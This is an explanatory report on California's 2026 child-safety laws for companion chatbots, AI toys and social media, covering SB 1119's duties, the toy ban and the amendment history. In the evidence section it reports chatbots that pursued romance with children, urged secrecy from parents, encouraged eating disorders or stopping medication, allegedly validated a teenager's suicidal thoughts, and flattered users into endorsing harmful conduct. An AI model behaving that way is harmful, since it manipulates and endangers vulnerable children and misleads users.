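# California's 2026 child-safety laws for AI and online platforms: what they require, who enforces them, and whether they will set a national standard

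## What did California enact in September 2026, and what did it build on?

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed thirteen bills meant to protect children from harm by chatbots, AI toys and social media. The best known sets conditions under which companies may offer companion chatbots to minors. California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Other bills ban toys that contain these chatbots, restrict "addictive" feeds for users under 16, and change how apps learn a user's age. Most of the duties begin in 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies comply with them. According to California Courts' *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026), the bills have drawn attention outside the state,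 partly because the legislators who wrote them hope to set a standard for other states.

Newsom signed the bills at the Bay Area Discovery Museum in Sausalito. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son Adam, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The chatbot law, SB 1119, is named Adam's Law in his memory. Wiener reported in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) that Newsom spoke of his own four children and of parents who "can't compete with the algorithms." In a written statement quoted in MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), he said, "Innovation comes with responsibility and protecting our children comes first." The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported that, a month before the signing, Meta had agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by a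 coalition of states that Facebook and Instagram had knowingly damaged teenagers' mental health.

### The thirteen bills

The prefix AB or SB shows whether a bill began in the Assembly or the Senate, the two houses of California's legislature. The table lists the bills in the package that public accounts identify. A dash marks a detail that those accounts leave open. Most of the dates come from Orrick, a law firm that tracks state online-safety laws.

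| Bill | Lead author | Subject | Whom it binds | First operative date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Padilla | Companion chatbots and children's safety | Operators of companion chatbots, chiefly those that admit minors | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 867 | — | Temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 | Makers and sellers of toys | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1709 | — | Addictive features for users under 16 | Covered platforms, meaning services with an addictive feed as a significant part of what they offer | January 1, 2027 |
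| AB 2 | — | Liability for injuries to children | Social media platforms that fail to use ordinary care | January 1, 2027 (default date) |
| AB 2246 | Wicks | Replacement of the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Businesses whose online services children are likely to use | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1856 (probable member) | — | Changes to the age signal that devices send to apps | Operating system providers, app stores, app developers | January 1, 2027 |
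| Number unconfirmed (AB 1946 is the closest match) | — | Duties to act on child sexual abuse material | Companies; exact scope unconfirmed | — |
| Six further bills, numbers unconfirmed | — | — | — | — |

The first five rows are reasonably well supported. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, singled out AB 1709 and SB 1119 from the thirteen bills. Wiener described AB 2 and SB 867 in an account of the same ceremony, and Orrick dates the signing of AB 2246 to September 10. The start date for AB 2 is based on the general rule that California laws take effect on the following January 1 unless they specify otherwise, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026).

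AB 1856 is certainly law, since Orrick lists the older statute on age signals "as amended by" it. It is very likely the bill in the package that CalMatters said "expands and revises age-checking requirements," but without a signing date, that match is unconfirmed.

The identity of the bill on abuse material is less certain. CalMatters described a measure that widens companies' responsibilities for acting on child abuse content but did not give its number. Two bills are possible matches, based on subject matter alone. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1946* (2026) carries the caption "Reporting mechanism: child sexual abuse material," which fits that description well. Senator Rubio's bill, California Senate's *SB 1276* (2026), would extend the crime of sexual exploitation of a child to streaming or accessing certain depictions, and would bring AI-generated images under the state's rules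 on reporting child abuse. It fits less well because its main subject is criminal law, though it could still be one of the six bills in the last row.

SB 813 and AB 1405 sometimes appear in the same news stories as the package but are not part of it. Newsom signed them earlier that week, and MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported them separately. SB 813 concerns the organizations that assess the risks of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. They matter here because SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to obtain an independent child-safety audit, and the auditor laws may well determine who is qualified to conduct it. Newsom signed other technology bills outside the package during the rest of the month, including one on customer-service chatbots that Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) summarizes.

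### Some terms of US law

A bill that passes both houses becomes a statute (a law made by the legislature) if the governor signs it or takes no action by the deadline, which was September 30 in 2026. The state then gives the final wording, known as the chaptered text, a chapter number (SB 1119 is chapter 190 of 2026). Earlier versions, including those quoted in the press, have no legal force.

A regulation ranks below a statute. A public agency writes it under authority that a statute grants, usually to fill in details the legislature preferred not to set itself. AB 1709, for example, names two addictive features, the addictive feed and autoplay, and lets the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, add more by regulation. The list of restricted features could therefore grow without a new vote in the legislature.

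Statutes also differ in who may enforce them. One common tool is the civil penalty, which a violator pays to the state rather than to the victim. The statute caps the amount, which does not depend on any victim's loss. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, which creates the age signal, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. According to Orrick, the maximum is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

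In a private suit, the injured person takes the company to court, which a statute allows only if it contains a private right of action. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots includes this right and lets a person injured by a violation claim the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation. The state's 2025 law on social media warning labels has no private right of action, so only the Attorney General can sue under it.

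An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. A court may order a company to end an unlawful practice. It may also, at the request of a company or trade group, stop the state from enforcing a law while judges consider whether the law is constitutional. Courts have done this with California's child-safety laws more than once.

Pre-emption is the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress could therefore undo much of the package, for instance by passing a national chatbot law that prevents states from adding their own rules.

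### The laws already in place

The 2026 bills amend, replace or rely on several earlier laws. Dinzeo (2026), in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*, argued that lawmakers had reached "a more mature phase," applying lessons from years of litigation. The first of the earlier laws, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, dealt with children's data. It required companies to assess the data-protection risks of their services, a requirement that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found unconstitutional. Frankfurt Kurnit explain that AB 2246 repeals the act and replaces it with a version that omits those assessments. The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026).

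The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, SB 976, followed in 2024. Announcing its signing that September, the Governor of California (2024) blamed "purposely designed features" for feeding destructive habits in children. The act bars platforms from sending notifications to minors during school hours and late at night. It also defines an addictive feed, roughly as a service that recommends or ranks other users' material based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. AB 1709 adopts this definition, so disputes over its meaning under the 2024 act will matter for the 2026 law too. A federal district court blocked parts of SB 976 on December 31, 2024, and the Ninth Circuit ruled on the case in September 2025. Orrick still lists the act as partly enjoined.

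On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed a group of bills presented as new safeguards for AI and social media (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). The 2026 package builds directly on three of them.

Before Adam's Law, California's law on companion chatbots was SB 243, by Senator Padilla, which has applied since January 1, 2026. Operators must maintain a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake a chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. Operators have further duties to users they know are minors, including reminding them to take a break at least every three hours. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service, video game bots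 that keep to the subject of the game, or simple voice-controlled speakers. SB 1119 adopts SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it has the same exclusions.

AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, requires operating systems to ask for the age of a device's user and pass an age bracket on to apps. Much of the 2026 package depends on it. According to Orrick's summary, SB 1119, AB 1709 and AB 2246 all refer to this act as the way for a company to find out which users are children. If a company does not determine users' ages, SB 1119 and AB 2246 require it to give every user the protections meant for children, while AB 1709 requires platforms to follow the age rules of SB 976.

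The last of the three, AB 56, requires social media platforms to show young users a health warning each day they use them, starting in 2027. Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) lists Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as the bill's author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as sponsors.

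### From the veto of AB 1064 to Adam's Law

Newsom vetoed one child-safety bill that same autumn, and SB 1119 grew out of that veto. AB 1064, also by Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. SB 243 was milder and required operators to adopt specific precautions. A company can document that it followed a protocol, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot that composes a new answer every time is incapable of a dangerous one. Under AB 1064, a cautious company might have concluded that it had to shut minors out.

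Newsom vetoed AB 1064 but promised to develop a new bill in 2026, building on SB 243, so that young people could use AI in a way that was "safe, age-appropriate, and in the best interests of children and their future." Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan still accused him of siding with "Big Tech" over more than 150 families, in Contra Costa News' *Governor signs social media warning label and nudification legislation* (2025).

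Californians can enact statutes by popular vote, and early in 2026 Common Sense Media, a leading critic of the AI industry and the sponsor of AB 1064, joined with OpenAI, one of the industry's largest companies, to propose a ballot measure that would have regulated chatbots comprehensively. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, a coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations criticized both the measure and the way its backers had put it forward, and preferred the ordinary legislative process. There is a practical argument for that preference, because chatbots change quickly and the legislature cannot freely amend a statute that voters have passed. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort.

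The initiative's framework survived in two bills. Padilla introduced SB 1119 in the Senate, while Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried the parallel AB 2023 in the Assembly. Both sought to build on the initiative, with provisions on age assurance, risk assessment, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. The bills were so similar that the committee's analysis of SB 1119 reproduces the authors' statement for AB 2023. Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee, so the analysis is not disinterested. By the time of the analysis, the Senate had passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, and the committee had passed AB 2023 by 13 to 2.

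Despite these margins, there was a fair amount of disagreement about the details. Children Now and Encode, two supporters of SB 1119, wanted a stronger bill. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature removed duties the coalition considered overly prescriptive. TechNet, an industry group, complained of overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups.

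SB 1119 changed before it reached Newsom. The June 25 version required an independent audit every year, once the Attorney General had written regulations for it. According to Orrick's summary, the final law requires a first audit by January 1, 2029, and then at least one every two years. The June version also allowed injured children to claim punitive damages, which are awarded on top of actual losses to punish the wrongdoer. Orrick's list of remedies in the final law does not include punitive damages, and it adds minimum thresholds for the harm a child must have suffered. Descriptions of the bill from the first half of 2026 are therefore an unreliable guide to what companies now have to do.

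OpenAI, which had helped propose a framework that SB 1119 drew on, supported the bill and said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." That support also shows how far the approach had shifted since AB 1064. SB 1119 allows a company to admit minors to a companion chatbot if it meets a long list of conditions.

### When the duties begin

Most of the laws take effect at the same time, but several duties begin later, and one law expires. The dates below come from Orrick, except AB 2's. They also cover the earlier laws whose duties begin or change in the same period.

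| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 1119, AB 1709, AB 2246 and the amended Digital Age Assurance Act take effect, as does AB 2 under the default rule. The toy ban of SB 867 begins. Platforms must show the warnings of AB 56. SB 976 starts to require that platforms reasonably determine whether a user is a minor. |
| July 1, 2027 | Operators that admit minors must have the main safeguards of SB 1119 in place. Operating system providers must have obtained an age for devices set up before 2027, and developers must have requested the age bracket for apps already in use. Annual safety reports under SB 243 begin. |
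| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first independent child-safety audit under SB 1119. |
| January 1, 2031 | The toy ban of SB 867 expires, unless the legislature extends it. |

Minors who use companion chatbots could lose a few protections in the first half of 2027, unless the chaptered text covers the interval in some other way. Orrick lists SB 243's special duties toward minors, such as the reminder required every three hours, as effective only until January 1, 2027, but operators have until July 1 to put SB 1119's main safeguards in place. Some parts of SB 1119 apply from January, and SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of every age, continues without a break.

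## What must a chatbot operator do for users under 18?

SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots either to find out which users are children, defined as anyone under 18, or to treat every user as a child. Operators that admit children must also assess their chatbots for risks, follow a protocol when a child may be suicidal, and run the service for children with restricted settings. The chaptered text places these duties in sections 21810 to 21818 of California's Business and Professions Code. Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027.

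### Which chatbots and companies the law covers

The definition of a companion chatbot still comes from SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of what its maker intended.

The exclusion for customer-service bots also covers bots used only for a business's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. To be excluded, a video game bot must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice-controlled speaker is excluded only if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor tends to provoke an emotional response.

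General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude very probably count as companion chatbots. The statute names no products, but these assistants converse about personal matters as readily as about work, and the first exemption is limited to bots that people use only for work. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, *Companion chatbots* (2026), staff wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, noting that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. The analysis does not discuss Claude, but the same reasoning applies to it. TechNet, which opposed the bill, also read the definition as covering general-purpose systems. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described companion chatbots more narrowly, as systems marketed specifically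 for emotional support. That description fits products like Replika, but the statutory definition does not depend on marketing.

An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The only exemptions are for colleges and universities when they offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and for organizations when they offer one exclusively to their own staff and contractors for work. The educational exemption does not cover primary and secondary schools.

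An operator that keeps minors out has much less to do. It must determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so. These lighter requirements would apply to Character.AI, which announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits.

### Age checks, or protection for everyone

From January 1, 2027, operators must either check users' ages or apply the protections for minors to everyone, a choice described in *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). An operator that checks ages relies first on the age signal and, if that fails, on the age rules of SB 976.

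If an operator applied the child protections to everyone, adults would face the same time limits as children until the operator had "actual knowledge" that they were adults. This would be unpopular with adults, so a company with a general assistant has a strong commercial reason to check ages.

The duties to assess risks and obtain audits bind only an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined," so a company that never determines anyone's age could argue that it is exempt. A court might well reject that argument, since the company plainly does admit children.

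### Risk assessment before release

An operator that admits children must carry out a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment concerns four "covered harms" that a child might suffer through using the chatbot:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child";
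- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy rights;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must summarize the results of any tests for each harm and describe its methods. It must cite the public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) and the research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests. It must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots. The operator can keep the assessment private but must publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

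A chatbot on the market before July 2027 appears to need no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it. Earlier versions of the bill set a deadline of July 1, 2027, for existing chatbots too. This exemption may matter little for the leading assistants because companies update them so often, but it could matter more for a small companion app whose owner rarely changes it.

### When a child may be suicidal

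An operator that admits children must have a documented crisis protocol that includes prompt support within the service and a clear referral to a suicide hotline, crisis text line or similar service. Accounts of the law differ on whether the operator must also tell a parent. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, lists notice to a parent among the requirements when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Orrick reads the final text as giving the operator a choice between a parent and a helpline.

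Orrick's reading is correct. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must take "at least one" of two actions. It can notify the parent, if the child has a linked parent account and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with the 988 national crisis line or an equivalent. Helpline access alone therefore satisfies the law, even when a parent's account is linked.

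Separately, if the operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, unless it has already done so or notice is not practicable. A helpline referral cannot replace this notice. The operator must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years.

Suppose that a 15-year-old girl with a linked parent account writes at 11:40 p.m. that she intends to end her life that night.

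1. The operator must already have told her, in language suited to her age, that a parent may receive an alert if the chatbot detects signs of risk.
2. The service must promptly refer her to a crisis service. The operator must also have reasonable measures in place to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or discouraging her from confiding in an adult.
3. The operator has to decide whether the threat is credible and imminent. The statute does not specify whether a person or software makes this decision, and it sets no time limit. A stated intention to act that night would be hard to classify as anything less.
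4. The operator must notify her parent as soon as practicable, give her a direct connection to a helpline, or do both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell her so. If an alert would expose her to serious harm, for instance from a violent parent, it must use the helpline.
5. If it notified the parent, it must preserve the conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm, and it may not delete her account while it has to keep them. If it offered only the helpline, this duty begins only if it learns that she has died or seriously harmed herself.

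The parent may be asleep at that hour, and the operator does not have to confirm that anyone has read the alert. A helpline connection works immediately, but only if the girl uses it. These are good reasons to both alert the parent and offer the helpline. However, the record-keeping rule gives the operator a slight incentive to offer only the helpline, because alerting a parent creates further duties.

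The law does not require a child to link a parent's account. If the girl had no linked parent account, the operator would have to provide the helpline connection but would not have to look for a parent at that point. If it later learned that she had seriously harmed herself, it would have to notify a parent "if practicable," which may be impossible without contact details.

The protocol covers only suicide and self-harm. A child who threatens to hurt someone else triggers none of these steps.

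### Default settings and parental controls

For child users, the operator must switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It must also limit each continuous session to one hour, and total use of all its companion chatbots to two hours a day. A parent with a linked account can raise, lower or remove these time limits. Without a linked account, the limits are fixed, even for a 17-year-old.

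The statute does not specify how long a break must last before a new session can begin. The daily limit applies separately to each operator, so a child can move to another company's chatbot after two hours. The statute also has no exception for emergencies. If the girl in the example reached her limit during the conversation, the operator would need a way to keep crisis help available after the chat closed.

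Memory here means using earlier conversations in later ones, except for information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or maintain preferences. The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their past chats so they can continue them later, as long as it does not build a lasting profile from those chats. The text also appears to allow memory by default for this age group if the operator has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator considers risky.

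Operators must let parents change each default setting and block access entirely for a child under 16. They must also promote these controls, for example through reminders and tutorials. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, they must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. They must also give the public a way to report incidents that put children at risk.

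### Prohibited outputs

An operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from producing fourteen kinds of output for children. Several concern immediate dangers. The chatbot should not encourage suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, the use of alcohol or narcotics, or violence or severe emotional harm toward others. It should not engage in or depict obscene or sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes. It also should not discourage a child from raising health and safety concerns with a suitable adult, or try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a federally regulated medical device built for that purpose.

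Other rules concern emotional attachment. The chatbot should not claim to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. It should not express or simulate romantic interest, claim to understand the child through a special relationship, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. The rule on flattery covers "excessive praise" that is disproportionate to the context, so it would allow congratulating a child on a good essay but might not allow calling a careless one a masterpiece. The chatbot also should not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often.

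The remaining prohibitions are on asking children for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, advertising in ways that break the law's rules, and encouraging children to evade parental controls or hide their use of the chatbot. The chatbot may still give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The operator must also remind children periodically during long conversations that they are dealing with AI, though the law does not set an interval.

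Because SB 1119 requires operators to take "reasonable measures," one bad reply does not by itself prove a violation. A court would have to decide whether the operator had done enough to prevent it. The test in the vetoed AB 1064 was whether a chatbot was foreseeably capable of harmful behavior.

### Advertising and personal data

An operator may not show children ads based on their activity across other companies' services, or use personal information from a child's chats to target ads. It may show clearly labeled ads based on the child's age, approximate location, or device, or on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. A child who asks about running shoes could therefore see an ad for them, but the operator could not add that interest to a profile.

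The law also bars operators from selling personal information they collect from a child through the chatbot. They may use or share it to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, and to meet legal obligations or defend legal claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had asked for a ban on training AI models on children's conversations. The final text does not explicitly ban this, and operators may argue that training helps "maintain" their service.

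### How the bill changed during the summer

LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists amendments on March 25, April 28, June 25, August 17 and August 28. The versions in CalMatters' legislative database (2026) show that the bill became stricter in several respects on August 17, then looser on August 28.

| Subject | June 25 version | August 17 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per continuous session, two hours a day | Same as August 17 |
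| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of any covered harm | Within 12 hours, for conversations about suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable in an imminent crisis, or helpline access instead |
| Memory | Deletion of chats within 48 hours, unless a parent agrees to memory | No memory or processing of personal information, except for safety | No memory by default, with looser rules at 16 and 17 |
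| Push notifications | Off overnight and during school hours | Off | Off |
| Flattery and attachment | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise, romantic interest or expressions of attachment | No excessive praise or romantic interest |
| General duty to avoid unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Records of children's chats | No specific rule | All chats, for the life of the chatbot plus ten years | Chats indicating serious self-harm or a risk of it, for at least three years |
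| Independent audits | Every year, once regulations were in place | First by July 1, 2027, then at least every two years | First by January 1, 2029, then every two years |

Lawmakers kept the time limits almost unchanged but dropped the annual audits and the 12-hour deadline for telling parents. They also dropped an August 17 rule that would have made operators report a child's death or serious self-harm to local authorities and the Attorney General within 12 hours. They removed a default ban on children giving the chatbot standing instructions, such as how it should address them.

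The August 28 amendments removed the ban on expressing emotional attachment to a child, but partly made up for it by adding "capable of emotion" to the list of things a chatbot should not claim to be. A chatbot that told a child it loved her would probably still be a problem for its operator. According to Senator Steve Padilla's office, the Assembly passed the final version 64 to 4.

The chaptered text also confirms the gap in protection in early 2027, because it deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without delaying the deletion. For six months, neither law will require operators to tell every known minor that the chatbot is AI, remind minors to take breaks, or take measures against sexually explicit images. SB 243's duties to users of all ages will continue, including a warning that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Another Padilla bill that would have amended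 the same section did not pass either; the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

### Evidence that chatbots harm minors

Lawmakers' evidence consisted largely of lawsuits, reports from parents and research on chatbot users in general. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots' conversations with accounts registered to children. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounted parents' reports of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to keep the relationships secret. Other chatbots encouraged eating disorders or claimed to be real people who felt abandoned. One told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the parents.

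These reports closely match the outputs that SB 1119 prohibits. They cannot show how common such conversations are, because parents report the bad ones and nobody counts the rest. The lawsuits have a similar limit, and many of their claims remain allegations. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026) reported that Adam Raine's parents say a chatbot guided him toward suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

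Direct tests are better evidence of what a chatbot does when a child asks for something dangerous. Fortune (2025) mentioned research by a watchdog group in which chatbots gave children dangerous advice about drugs, alcohol and eating disorders. That supports a duty to take preventive measures in those areas. But to judge whether an operator's measures are reasonable, a court or regulator would want to know how often its chatbot gives such advice, over how many conversations, and whether it does worse as a conversation gets longer. The risk assessments could supply some of these figures, but operators do not have to publish them.

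In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and other Stanford computer scientists found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often on average than people recruited online did. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for conflicts and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such chatbots more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The experiment concerned users in general, so it does not show whether children react more strongly.

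The case for restricting memory is more theoretical. Dohnány and colleagues, from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, argued in 2025 that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can reinforce each other's distorted beliefs, creating an "echo chamber of one," and that greater personalization may make this worse. The committee's analysis cites no study for the one-hour and two-hour limits, which appear to be a judgment about what is sensible.

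Even a low failure rate would affect many children. According to a 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, which the committee cited, about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, with 24% using them at least weekly and 11% daily. The committee also quoted research that found benefits, including comfort and company for people under stress or with little access to human support. A safeguard that drives teenagers away from a chatbot they find helpful therefore also deprives them of such benefits.

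### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter from April, welcomed the decision to let minors use AI with safeguards. Its main complaint was that the bill was vague. The coalition argued that children differ so much in age and resilience that no company can predict what would cause severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child." It also thought the rule against diagnosing or treating a child could cover ordinary wellness advice. This uncertainty might lead companies to stop offering such tools to children.

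Lawmakers addressed some of these concerns by adopting the coalition's proposed language on privacy and discrimination almost verbatim and limiting the data rules to information that operators gather through the chatbot. They kept the psychological harm test and the diagnosis rule. The objection about diagnosis still has some force, since the final text doesn't distinguish between treating a child and suggesting more sleep.

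The coalition also wanted the legislature to wait and learn from SB 243, but weakened its argument by writing that the law takes effect only on July 1, 2027. Annual reporting begins on that date, but the main duties had applied since January 2026. TechNet more accurately noted that there was still no record of whether SB 243 worked. Supporters replied by pointing to the deaths and injuries already alleged in court.

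TechNet complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 overlapped. SB 243 required break reminders every three hours, while SB 1119 required "periodic" notices, and the two laws set different standards for sexual content. Deleting SB 243's duties toward minors resolved both conflicts but created the six-month gap. Operators still need a crisis protocol for all users and a more detailed one for children, although a single document could presumably satisfy both requirements.

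TechNet also objected to applying the same time limits to a companionship app and to an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The final law applies the same limits to both, so a student with no linked parent account could run out of time halfway through an assignment.

The American Innovators Network argued that annual assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for startups. The final law ties assessments to new releases instead of requiring them every year, and it exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. The other duties apply to companies of every size. Several large companies already offer similar features, so they have less to build. By the July hearing, OpenAI had announced linked parent accounts, memory controls, and alerts when a teenager is in acute distress, and Meta had introduced daily time limits.

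### Child advocates and privacy

Several groups wanted the law to go further. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The final law bans simulated romance but not simulated friendship. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego wanted California to follow a New York bill that built on the language of AB 1064.

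Newsom's veto message on AB 1064 helps explain that compromise. He argued that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI by preventing them from using it. A complete ban on friendly behavior might have come close to barring them from chatbots, since friendliness is hard to separate from the way most chatbots talk.

Monitoring for crises also creates a privacy problem, because an operator has to analyze what children write, including things they may have told nobody else. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, warned that companies could use such disclosures for advertising. SB 1119 addresses this risk by limiting how operators use data, and its final version drops the August plan to store every child's conversations for years.

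Some teenagers may still hesitate to confide in a chatbot once they learn that it might alert a parent. The exception for alerts that would endanger a child applies only before serious self-harm occurs. Afterwards, the operator must notify a parent whenever practicable, with no express exception for an abusive home. The law also preserves parents' ability to request their child's personal information under California's general privacy law.

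## Which AI toys are banned, and until when?

SB 867 prohibits making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot and are intended for children under 16, from January 1, 2027, until January 1, 2031. It makes no exception for toys with good safety features. SB 1119, also by Senator Padilla, is less strict about companion chatbots outside toys, which it lets minors use under certain conditions.

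### What the ban forbids

Section 22604.5 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bars anyone from manufacturing, selling or exchanging such a toy, possessing one with intent to sell or exchange it, or offering one to a retailer. The chaptered text gives no start date, so the default date for new California laws applies.

The phrase "no person" covers individuals as well as companies, so read literally, the law would stop a parent from reselling an AI toy online. Families may keep the toys they already own, and the law does not require recalls or refunds. It has no exception for old stock, so shops must stop selling any AI toys they still have on January 1. A company that keeps running the chatbot inside toys it sold earlier will probably count as an operator under SB 1119 and have to follow that law's rules for children.

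The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they "knowingly" sold a banned toy. The final text does not include that word, so a shop could break the law by selling a plush toy without realizing it contained a chatbot. The ban is in the same chapter of the code as SB 243, so people injured by a violation can sue.

### Four borderline products

The ban covers only toys that include a companion chatbot. A toy is any physical product that a company makes, designs or markets for children under 16 to play with. The ban uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, including its exclusions.

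A plush toy that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is the clearest case because it can answer almost any question and chat like a friend. Its maker's best defense would probably be that a toy that forgets everything when a child switches it off cannot sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions," as the statute's definition of a companion chatbot requires. But the statute does not define an interaction, and if every question and answer counts as one, a single long conversation would be enough.

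A doll that plays recorded phrases when squeezed is legal, because its replies do not adapt to the child. Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, would be a harder case. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that the doll sent a child's recorded speech to the manufacturer's servers, where software picked the most relevant of thousands of prewritten lines. Weeks after a conversation, the doll could refer to details from it. The statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and choosing a scripted line might qualify. Hello Barbie left the market because of privacy concerns, but a similar new toy would raise the same question.

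A smart speaker marketed to families is normally not a toy, since people buy it to play music or answer questions. A speaker that remembered a child and talked like a friend would lose SB 243's exclusion for simple speakers, but it still would not be a toy. A children's edition could count as one if the company shaped it like an animal and advertised it for pretend play.

The ban is least certain to cover an ordinary toy paired with a chatbot app on a phone, because the statute does not define what it means for a toy to "include" a chatbot. Requiring the AI model to be inside the toy would make little sense, since many AI toys depend on models that other companies run. A doll that speaks through its own loudspeaker while a phone app generates the words would therefore probably be banned. A plain doll sold with a download code for a chatbot of the same name probably would not be, because the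 app is not a physical product and the doll works without it. Toy makers could use this gap to avoid the ban, although whoever ran the app would still have to comply with SB 1119.

The law also has no exemption for educational toys, so a robot that teaches spelling through play and also acts as the child's friend would be banned. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would not prohibit educational technologies, which is true of many but not all of them.

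### How the age limit changed

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Toys* (2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or younger. Amendments in February extended the bill to toys for anyone under 18, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), and brought the ban under SB 243's enforcement rules. The limit was still 18 in June, but lawmakers lowered it to 16 in August. According to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), the Assembly passed the final version by 74 votes to 1, and no senator voted against it.

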